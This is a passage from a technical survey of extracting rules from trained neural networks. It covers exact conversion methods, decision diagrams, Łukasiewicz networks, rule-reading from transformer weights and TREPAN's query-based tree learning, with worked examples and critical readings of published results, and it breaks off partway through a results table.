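In the last task, the network steers a simulated sheepdog. That task and the skin-colour task have fewer exact rules than approximate ones, because C5.0 needs many one-input conditions to approximate a sloping boundary. But Nguyen and colleagues also pruned the trees with C5.0's method, which relies on examples, so the EC-DT counts may leave out regions that no example reached.

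Individual EC-DT rules are much longer than those from C5.0. For skin colour, C5.0 produced a rule with three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has 11 conditions, each on a weighted sum of red, green and blue. Ten specify which hidden units are on, and the last gives the answer.

EC-DT's running time roughly doubles with each added hidden unit. On HIGGS, it took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and nearly 24 days for 30. At that rate, 40 units would take about 67 years. The algorithm creates every combination before it deletes the impossible ones, so a method that created only the possible ones could save time when the network has few inputs.

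Explaining a single answer takes much less computation than converting the whole network. It only requires running the input through the network, noting which units are on, and writing out the rule for that pattern. EC-DT did this in 0.0035 seconds on average, faster than LIME and Anchor, which sample the network's answers near the input. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also limits the conversion. It seeks an equivalent tree for a given set of decisions, with a path for each one.

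### Exact rules for categorical inputs

*NN2Rules* produces conditions that are easier to read, such as "colour is red", but it requires every input feature to have a fixed list of values. In its example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe:

n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n2 = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The answer is "ripe" if n1 + n2 ≥ 1. Each tomato has exactly one colour and one size. Both units have an activation of 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The exact rules are therefore "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe".

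For larger networks, the algorithm describes each unit as a list of rules about the inputs, each paired with the linear function the unit computes when that rule applies. To describe a unit in the next layer, the algorithm combines the rules of the units that feed it, adds their weighted functions, and works out when the total exceeds the threshold.

Combining the lists could be slow, because six units with 100 rules each have a trillion combinations. *NN2Rules* avoids this by making every rule list the features in the same order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so the combined list has at most 600 rules. However, the fixed order splits some rules into several. If size alone decided the answer but colour came first, each rule about size would become one rule for every colour.

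The tests used networks with hidden layers of six and three units, and numerical features divided into three ranges. The full rule lists had 100% fidelity. The shorter lists below contain only the rules that applied to at least one training example. The last column is for a simplified version of TREPAN that used only the training examples:

| Data | Full list | Short list | Short list's fidelity | On the network's errors | Tree, on the network's errors |
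| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Nursery places | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.5% |

On the nursery data, dropping only 38 of 280 rules cut the list's fidelity on the network's errors to about half, well below that of the tree. If the purpose is to find the network's faults, this contradicts the conclusion in *NN2Rules* that one can "safely" prune the lists. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 32 such errors (and 13 for cars), so the figures are imprecise, but the full list reproduces every one of them.

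### Decision diagrams and circuits

When the inputs are 0 or 1, a decision diagram can be much smaller than a list of rules. It tests one input at a time, like a decision tree, but several paths can lead to the same node. In an ordered diagram, every path tests the inputs in the same order.

Integer weights make such a diagram easy to build. Unit A, from the earlier examples, is on when 2B + 2C + 2D − 2E > 3. Its diagram tests B, C, D and E in that order, with a running total kept along each path. After C, the total is 2 whether only B or only C is true, so the rest of the calculation is the same and the two paths can share a node. A path ends as soon as the remaining inputs cannot change the answer. The diagram has six tests: one of B, two of C, two of D and one of E.

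The saving is much greater for a majority vote over 21 inputs, which needs 352,716 conjunctions but only 121 tests in the diagram. The diagram is this small because it records only how many inputs so far are true and how many are false, and it can stop when either number reaches 11.

If the absolute values of n integer weights add up to W, there are at most W + 1 possible totals at each step, so the diagram has at most n(W + 1) tests. Multiplying by a power of ten turns decimal weights into integers, but weights with many digits become huge integers, so few paths may share a total. Kennedy, Kindo and Choi note that compiling a unit with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so they studied how to train a unit to have a compact diagram.

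A binary network has only on/off units, so one can compile each unit separately and connect the results into a logic circuit whose size is the sum of the sizes of its parts. Some papers, such as *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), use −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, but converting between the two only rescales the weights and shifts the thresholds. The circuit is exact for a network trained with step units. Rounding a sigmoid or ReLU network to make it binary would bring back the errors of the layer-by-layer methods.

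Treating the seven pieces of Zilke's eight-input XOR network as step units and keeping them separate gives a circuit of 21 gates, whereas substitution produces rules containing 1,024 conditions. A single ordered diagram for the same function needs only 15 tests, because the only information needed about earlier inputs is whether an odd or even number of them were true.

The circuit is easy to obtain but hard to analyze, since there is no known fast method for counting the inputs that make an arbitrary circuit output "yes". With a diagram, we can count them in one pass from the leaves to the root. For A, the count is 5 of 16 inputs. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses diagrams for this kind of quantitative analysis of binarized networks. But turning the whole circuit into one diagram can take far more time and space than compiling its units one by one.

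### Łukasiewicz networks

One can also train a network so that its weights spell out a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

When the values are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". They behave differently for values in between. For example, if x and y are both 0.5, then "x and y" is 0.

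Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With two inputs x and y of weight 1, a threshold of 1 gives exactly "x and y", and a threshold of 0 gives exactly "x or y". More generally, suppose p inputs have weight 1, n have weight −1, which negates them, and the rest have weight 0. The unit is an "and" of all p + n conditions if its threshold is p − 1, and an "or" of them if its threshold is −n. If every unit fits one of these two cases, one can read the whole network as a formula without approximation.

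Integer weights alone do not guarantee this. A unit with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 computes "at least 2 of 3" on binary inputs, which is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". For such units, Leandro tries splitting the unit into a tree of two-input units and keeps the split with the highest similarity

λ = exp(−mean absolute error)

Here one candidate is "(x1 and x2) or x3". It is wrong for one of the eight binary inputs, where only x3 is true, so λ is exp(−0.125), or about 0.88. The other kind of split, "(x1 or x2) and x3", does equally well. A theorem of McNaughton that Leandro cites shows that an exact formula exists, but splitting the unit this way does not find it.

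Training has to drive the weights to −1, 0 or 1, and Leandro compares three ways to do this. Levenberg–Marquardt, a second-order method, may or may not end near integer weights. The other two methods always produce integer weights. Straight-through estimation rounds the weights whenever the network computes an answer, and proximal regularization penalises weights that are not near an integer. Leandro also adds residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and merge it with the output. The merging unit has two weights of 1, so it is exactly an "and" if its threshold is 1 and exactly an "or" if its threshold is 0. This makes the top of the formula exact, but it helps little if the other branch has no readable formula.

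Leandro ran ten trials on each of six small datasets. Levenberg–Marquardt with residual connections reached integer weights in all ten trials on MONK-3, nine on heart disease and none on breast cancer. Even when the data were a complete truth table generated from a known formula, the method found an exact match in only one of ten trials for one formula and five of ten for another.

The best result was on MONK-3, one of the MONKS problems, whose inputs describe robots. One of the ten trials gave "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was 97.2% accurate, while the average over all ten was 71.4%. The formula presumably means that the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue. Leandro attributes the 2.8% of errors to noise in the data. But in the usual definition of MONK-3, only the training examples are noisy, and the answer is also "yes" for any robot with a green jacket and a sword.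 Exactly 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%, meet that condition and have octagonal bodies. The formula therefore represents the network exactly, but the network learned only part of the concept.

Another formula, for heart disease, uses five of 22 features and has a reported accuracy of 85.0%. All its units fit the two exact cases. Its origin is less clear. Leandro attributes it to a proximal trial but also reports that all ten proximal trials on this dataset produced the same constant answer, with an accuracy of 60.0%.

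The formula is also harder to read than it looks. One part is "not blood pressure and not ST depression and not blocked vessels", where each feature has a value from 0 to 1. This equals max(0, 1 − the sum of the three values). It is therefore an oblique condition, which depends on the features' combined value, so a high value of one feature can make up for a low value of another.

### Exact rules that are too long to read

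The 12,802 rules for income are too many for a person to read, although they describe a network with only nine hidden units. The network's weights are a shorter description and equally exact. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that, in the kind of network they study, M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. Converting a network into a tree writes out these shared weights many times. A long rule set, even an exact one, is not an explanation if an explanation has to be something a person can take in.

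The usual reply is that a computer can search and check the rules. The conditions in an activation-pattern rule are linear inequalities, so a linear programming solver can quickly determine whether any input satisfies a rule together with an extra condition. For example, one could check whether the two-unit network at the start of this section ever outputs "yes" when x2 is at most 0.7. The first rule requires x1 ≤ x2, so x1 + x2 could be at most 1.4, which is too low for a "yes". The second requires x2 > 0.75. These two checks show that the network never outputs "yes" for any of the infinitely many inputs with x2 ≤ 0.7. Similarly, a program could search the income rules for people whose predicted income depends on whether they come from the United States.

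This reply is correct, but it justifies the rules as a database to consult, not as an explanation to read. It also doesn't establish that the conversion is worth doing, since programs can check many such claims directly on the network. The rule for a single input is more useful to a person, but before simplification it has one oblique condition for every hidden unit, or 1,000 conditions for a network with 1,000 hidden units. A slightly different input might also fall under another rule.

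## Reading rules from the weights of transformers

Exact conversion can produce thousands of rules for a network with only nine hidden units. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have thousands of units per layer and contain attention, which none of the earlier methods handles. Researchers have therefore either read rules from small parts of a trained transformer or changed a transformer's design or training to make its weights easier to read.

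### How a transformer processes text

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which enters the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result. Every position in the text has its own stream.

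A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and resemble ordinary hidden layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has one set of weights that determines which positions it copies from and another that determines what it copies.

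To decide where to look, a head compares the current position (the query) with itself and every earlier position (the keys). Each comparison gives a score s, and the head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of position i = e^(si) / (sum of e^(sj) over all positions j so far)

An attention head adds up what it copies from each position, weighted by that position's share of the attention. Suppose the word "If" has a score of 2 for the current token, and three other tokens have a score of 0. "If" then gets 71% of the attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 3, "If" gets only 24%, although its score is still 2.

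### Why the older methods do not carry over

The rules for unit A were readable because its inputs had names, but the numbers in a residual stream have no names. A single unit in a transformer also often responds to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí explain this by superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

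The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded activations. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. A feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and many features respond to something people can name, such as vehicles. But the features are learned from data, so rules about them no longer come from the weights alone.

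There are also far more possible inputs. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives more than 10^300 possible sequences of 64 tokens. A rule about text must either specify the positions of its tokens or hold wherever they occur.

Attention causes a further problem because its shares change continuously with the text and multiply values that also change. An attention head therefore has no linear regions like those of a ReLU network. The sufficiency condition for single units doesn't help much either, because it needs a limit on the effect of the open inputs, and enough competing tokens can push the share of "If" arbitrarily close to zero.

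### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, accept approximate rules and look for them one head at a time. They use one sparse autoencoder for the features that enter a head and another for the features in its output. For each output feature, they calculate two kinds of score:

value score(k) = dkᵀ WVᵀ u

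attention score(q, k) = dqᵀ WQᵀ WK dk

Here dk and dq are the directions of input features k and q, u is the direction that detects the output feature, and WV, WQ and WK are the head's weight matrices. The value score measures how much copying feature k raises or lowers the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to one with feature k.

These scores lead to different forms of rule:

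- A skip-gram rule, "[k] ... [q] → output", applies if both scores are positive. The output feature becomes active when q is present and k occurred at the same position or earlier.
- An absence rule involves a distractor, which attracts more attention from q than k does and has a negative value score. The output feature is active only if the distractor is absent.
- A counting rule depends on how often a feature occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another.

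Two features from the first layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model, illustrate the scores:

| Key | Query | Value score | Attention score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If | then | 0.139 | 0.132 |
| :// | com | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | com | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The top row gives the rule "[If] ... [then]". The other two rows belong to a feature that is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero, so the word probably suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://".

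The autoencoder for the inputs has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million pairs. The search for skip-gram rules therefore narrows them down:

1. Keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of their two scores. Alternatively, rank them by how strongly a small change in a pair's attention score would affect the output feature on some training examples.
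4. Take as many pairs as desired from the top of the list, and predict that the output feature is active if any of them applies.

Once the features exist, computing the scores and the first ranking requires only the weights. The alternative ranking also requires text. Friedman and colleagues trained the output autoencoders on 2 billion tokens of text.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on 100 output features from every head in GPT-2 small, or about 14,400 features. For each feature, the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated it most strongly from random texts that did not activate it. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, but they show the results only in charts and give no overall score. The ranking that uses text found more of the true activations with few rules, but it also produced more false positives. Features in higher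 layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

They acknowledge that the test is lenient. A random text rarely resembles the texts that activate a feature, so a rule that is too broad can still get a high score. For example, ignoring "twitter" would barely lower the score of the rule "[://] ... [com]", because few random texts contain a Twitter address.

The absence rules are the best argument for reading the weights here. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which are unlikely to contain the words that keep it off, called distractors. Reading the weights finds these words directly. Using a rough test on the highest-scoring pair of each feature, Friedman and colleagues found a distractor for a majority of features overall. For the first layer, they report the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. They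 also added distractors to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. On average, the activation fell further with each extra copy, up to the four they tried.

They give only a few examples of counting rules. In one, a first-layer feature tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

Some of the errors come from treating each pair separately. A position usually has several active features, and the head adds up the scores of all their pairs. For instance, the pair "If" and "then" might have a positive score, but features that encode a long distance between the two words might cancel it. The search also assumes that the features that attract attention are the ones whose content matters. A head that detects whether the previous word is an adjective would break this assumption, because position determines where it attends and the kind of word determines what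 it copies.

Rules for the first layer can be written in terms of the input words. In later layers, the conditions are features that need rules of their own, and tracing them back to the words would require either describing or ignoring the MLP layers in between. The output features also have no formal description, so the rules predict when a feature is active but not which word the model will choose.

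### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, deal with the MLP layers by changing their design. In many current language models, each hidden unit of an MLP layer computes two weighted sums, passes one through a curved function and multiplies the results. A bilinear layer leaves out the curved function:

activation = (w · x)(v · x) = sum of wi vj xi xj over all pairs of inputs i and j

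Every pair of inputs now has a fixed coefficient that one can calculate from the weights. By combining the hidden units, one gets a table of coefficients, called an interaction matrix, for any output feature. A standard method from linear algebra, eigendecomposition, rewrites this table as a sum of squares:

output = λ1(v1 · x)² + λ2(v2 · x)² + ...

The full sum exactly equals the layer's output in the chosen direction. If a few λ's are much larger than the rest, their terms alone approximate it well.

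For example, suppose an output feature should respond only when a negation n and a negative sentiment b are both present. The product nb does this, and it equals ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)². If only one of the two is 1, the squares cancel. If both are 1, the result is 1.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a language model trained on children's stories. One of its features promotes words such as "good" after a negation if the model would otherwise have favoured words such as "bad". The feature's interaction matrix has one large positive λ (0.62) and one large negative λ (−0.66). Together, these two terms have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature is active. Written as a rule, the feature is "if negation and negative sentiment, then promote positive words". They chose this example by hand, so we can't infer from it how many features are this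 simple.

A broader test covered one layer in each of three transformers, with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. For most output features, two terms were enough for the approximation to have a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activation, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation in activation, and the test does not show whether the approximation is near zero when the feature should be off.

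The result also depends on the sparse autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction of the activations improved only slightly. So the weights give the exact interactions between features, but whether those interactions are simple depends on the features, which are learned from data.

Image classifiers don't need an autoencoder, because their outputs already have names. For handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues could keep only a handful of terms per digit and lose about 0.01% accuracy. They also used the weights alone to design patterns that, when added to the images, made the classifier misread digits. This is good evidence that the terms describe what the classifier responds to.

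Using bilinear layers reduces capability only slightly. Among language models with about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version had a loss (prediction error, so lower is better) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the usual design, SwiGLU, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, by gradually removing the curved function during further training. This raised its loss by about 0.05, so it gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. They measured only the loss of the converted model, so their claim that reading weights is viable "even for large language models" goes beyond what they tested. The attention layers also keep their usual design, with all the difficulties described above.

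### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole transformer readable by removing most of its connections. They trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

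To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers looked for a "circuit", the smallest part of the model that still performs the task well. A pruning algorithm learned which units and channels to delete, and fixed each deleted one at its average activation. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At the same level of task performance, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

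Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value that shows its kind.
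3. The model closes the string with the same kind of mark.

The circuit amounts to two if-then rules, one for each kind of mark. But it uses only nine of the 41 connections that its units and attention channels have to the rest of the network, so the rules describe only what these parts do in this task.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to this average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. The circuit therefore implies that the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this error, and that ordinary models of similar ability do too. They also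 made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and Gao and colleagues could explain it only in outline. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit or the bracket circuit without examples of the task. They are more optimistic about the remaining circuit, which handles strings, but they used task data to find that one too.

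The pruning algorithm shares a weakness with MofN. It minimises the circuit's size and its errors on the task, rather than its disagreement with the full model, so a circuit could do the task well by a method that the model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the model computes. Gao and colleagues did find that deleting the circuits from the full model severely harmed its performance, which shows that the deleted parts matter but not that the proposed explanation is right. The bracket errors are stronger evidence for the explanation, because it predicted them and they occurred in the full model.

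Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to fully interpret the most capable models this way.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other kind. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

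### Describing single weights

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), examines the surviving weights one at a time, without choosing a task first. It sets a weight to zero and records where in a collection of texts the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short Python functions meant to describe these places. One weight, for example, affects predictions at the words "import" and "from".

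To test a description, they restore the weight only at the places it picks out. At least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss must return. If they restore the weight everywhere else instead, at most 25% may return. The description must also cover no more than half of all positions. The "robust" column below gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions also passed a stricter test on ten new samples of text:

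| Model | Same text | Robust on new text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that "the great majority of parameters" in these models have explanations, but they are counting the zero weights too. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, the share would be at least 99% even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

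The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does. The method produces them by running the model on text with and without the weight, so, unlike Friedman's scores, it does not derive rules from the weights themselves. Some weights may have a simple purpose that the Python functions cannot express, because the functions test only nearby tokens.

### MIPS: a complete program from a small network

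For comparison, much smaller networks sometimes allow a full translation. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step. MIPS works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task, and choose the smallest that makes no errors on the test data.
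2. Rewrite the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's answers unchanged, then round weights within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and look for clusters that correspond to bits or whole numbers. (If each update is a weighted sum, MIPS can find the whole-number pattern from the weights.)
4. List how each state and input lead to the next state and the output, and search for the shortest formulas that fit the list.

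For a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS found the method taught in schools. At each position, with input bits c and d and a carry b, the program computes:

output = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a program-checking tool, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. This doesn't prove that the network also adds correctly, because step 3 relied on recorded states and the network might behave differently on longer inputs.

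Step 2 can make programs much easier to read. The program for adding up the last five numbers contained constants such as 198 and 483 and updated its variables in obscure ways when this step was left out, but with the step included it stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model when Michaud and colleagues ran the test in January 2024, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all of MIPS's 30 failures came from the translation. Some networks had states too noisy to match whole numbers exactly. Others stored information as continuous quantities, for example when finding the most frequent number in a list.

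The method needs a network trained to be as small as possible, though the network need not be less capable at its task. The hidden states contained 1 to 81 numbers, and 16 of the tasks needed only one number. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work.

### How much of a model the rules cover

| Approach | Size of the networks | What researchers described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rules | About 124 million parameters | When individual features in the output of attention heads are active |
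| Bilinear layers | 33 to 335 million parameters | Approximate activations of features in one layer of each model |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three of 20 simple tasks, explained by hand |
| MIPS | Hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers | The whole task, for 32 of 62 tasks |

None of these transformer projects reports how often its rules would predict the same next token as the model. That figure would measure the rules' fidelity, and the available measures can't replace it. Even if 100 rules per feature perfectly described the attention features in GPT-2 small, a full description would still need rules for the MLP layers and for how features combine across layers. The attention rules alone would number about 29 million, since there are 144 heads with 2,048 features each.

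## Learning rules from a network's answers to queries

Query-based extraction avoids most of the difficulties of reading a transformer's weights, because it uses only inputs and outputs. It resembles learning rules from any labelled data, except that the network can label any input, so there is no shortage of examples.

### From searching for rules to learning them

Saito and Nakano, Gallant, and Thrun all treated rule extraction as a search: their programs generated candidate rules and tested each against the network. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated it as a learning problem instead. A learning algorithm tries to learn the function that the network computes, using the network as an "oracle" that answers its queries.

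In this first version, as Craven later explained, the questions were "subset queries". Each one asks whether the network gives a certain answer for every input that meets a list of conditions. With such an oracle, one can turn a single example into a general rule. Take unit A from the earlier examples, which is on when 2B + 2C + 2D − 2E > 3, and the input where B, C and D are true and E is false. The unit is on, so the first rule is "if B and C and D and not E, then A". One then tries to drop each condition:

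1. Without B, the sum is always at least 4, so the rule still holds and B can go.
2. Without C as well, the sum could be 2, so C stays.
3. Without D, the sum could again be 2, so D stays.
4. Without "not E", the sum could be 2 when E is true, so "not E" stays.

This gives "if C and D and not E, then A" after four queries. That is no saving for a unit this small, which has only 16 conjunctions to search. But each extra input adds only one query per rule, while doubling the number of conjunctions. Turning one promoter sequence into a rule takes 57 queries, one for each position, whereas there are about 110 million sets of four conditions to search.

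Craven and Shavlik described algorithms for learning both conjunctions and M-of-N rules. In their experiments, learning was more efficient than search. Learning reduces the work of finding each rule but not the number of conjunctions needed, which is a good reason to learn M-of-N rules as well.

Subset queries are hard to answer if the network is supposed to be a black box. A promoter rule that specifies four of the 57 letters covers 4^53 sequences, or about 8 × 10^31, which is too many to run through the network. For a single unit, checking the sufficiency condition answers the query immediately. For a network with hidden layers, Craven suggests validity interval analysis, which requires the weights.

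TREPAN, the algorithm that followed, instead uses "membership queries", each of which gives the network a single input and records the output. Craven gives three reasons for the change: membership queries take less computation, they work with almost any kind of model, and methods such as validity interval analysis may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary. But the output for one input proves nothing about other inputs, so TREPAN's rules are generalisations from a sample.

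### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven notes that the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks". The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and label them with its answers, including the wrong ones.
2. Choose the leaf of the tree where another test could improve fidelity most.
3. Choose a test that separates the network's answers at this leaf, and add a branch for each outcome.
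4. For each new branch, invent further inputs if too few training examples reach it, and label them with the network.
5. Close a branch if all the inputs that reach it get the same answer and there are enough of them. Otherwise return to step 2, until the tree reaches its size limit.

Decision-tree learners often run short of examples deeper in the tree. If 400 examples split evenly at each test, each branch has only 25 left after four tests, and the fifth test has to be chosen using only those 25. TREPAN can always invent enough inputs to bring the number back up to a chosen minimum, which was 1,000 in the experiments below.

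TREPAN invents an input by drawing a value for each feature from a model of that feature's distribution. For a feature with a fixed list of values, the model is the frequency of each value in the training data. For a continuous feature, it is the average of small bell curves centred on the training values. The input must also meet every condition on the path to the branch it is invented for.

The model treats the features as independent, so it can produce unrealistic inputs. Suppose two yes/no features always have the same value in the training data, and each is true half the time. If the model draws them independently, they will differ in half of the invented inputs. TREPAN partly corrects this by making a new model from the training examples that reach a branch, if a statistical test shows that their values are distributed differently from those used for the previous model. After the tree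 tests the first feature, the second feature is also true in every training example in the "true" branch, so the new model no longer produces inputs in which the two differ.

Drawing inputs is more complicated below an M-of-N test. Craven works through a case in which at least one of two conditions must hold, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one condition to satisfy, with chances of 2/5 and 3/5, and draws everything else from the model. Both conditions then hold in 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the inputs drawn. If the features are independent, both should hold in only 25% of the inputs that pass the test (1/6 divided by 2/3), so the method does not give the features' joint distribution under the constraints, although Craven writes that it does. TREPAN draws too many inputs that satisfy more conditions than the test requires. Drawing complete inputs and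 discarding those that fail the test would remove this bias, although it would waste some draws.

The score for choosing the next leaf N is

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 90%, scores 0.04. One that 5% reach, with a fidelity of 50%, scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands the first leaf although its answers are much better. The score is simply the share of all inputs on which the tree goes wrong at that leaf. Expanding the worst leaf first also means that someone who stops early has a small tree that already covers the commonest disagreements.

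TREPAN compares tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If a share p of the inputs at a leaf get the answer "on", the uncertainty (entropy) is

H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H is 1 when the answers are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. The gain is H at the leaf minus the average H of its branches, with each branch weighted by how many inputs go down it.

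Craven's five-input unit, which is on if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} are true, shows how this leads to an M-of-N test. Consider a leaf that exactly the 16 inputs with x1 true reach. The unit is on for eight of them, so H is 1. The search then adds one condition at a time and either keeps M the same or raises it by one:

| Test | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| x2 | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of {x2, x3} | 0.31 |
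| at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} | 1.00 |

The last test separates the answers perfectly. Adding conditions can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so TREPAN accepts a longer test only if it divides the inputs in a significantly different way. It also never uses a feature in two M-of-N tests on the same path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies all the tests on a path could become a hard search problem. *X-TREPAN* (Karim and Zhou, 2015) describes two of Craven's simpler variants of TREPAN, one with single-feature tests and one with "or" tests, and extends the method to networks that output a number instead of a class.

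A branch closes when the inputs that reach it have all received the same answer and there are at least

z²(1 − ε)/ε

of them. Here ε is the share of exceptions one is willing to tolerate, and z depends on the required confidence. With ε at 5% and a confidence of 95%, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 inputs. A closed branch can therefore still contain exceptions. Finally, TREPAN merges neighbouring leaves that predict the same class, which makes the tree shorter without changing any of its answers.

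### Four datasets and a limit of 15 tests

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems with between 13 and 64 features. The heart data cover 303 patients. The voting data cover 435 members of the US Congress, and the task is to predict each member's party from their votes. The other two tasks are to recognise promoters, this time using 468 DNA sequences, and to recognise regions of DNA that code for proteins, using 20,000 examples. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests and, for comparison, trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 directly on the data. ID2-of-3 also uses M-of-N tests, so comparing TREPAN with it shows how much of any improvement comes from the form of the tests.

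All the figures below are for test examples:

| Data | Networks | TREPAN | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN's fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
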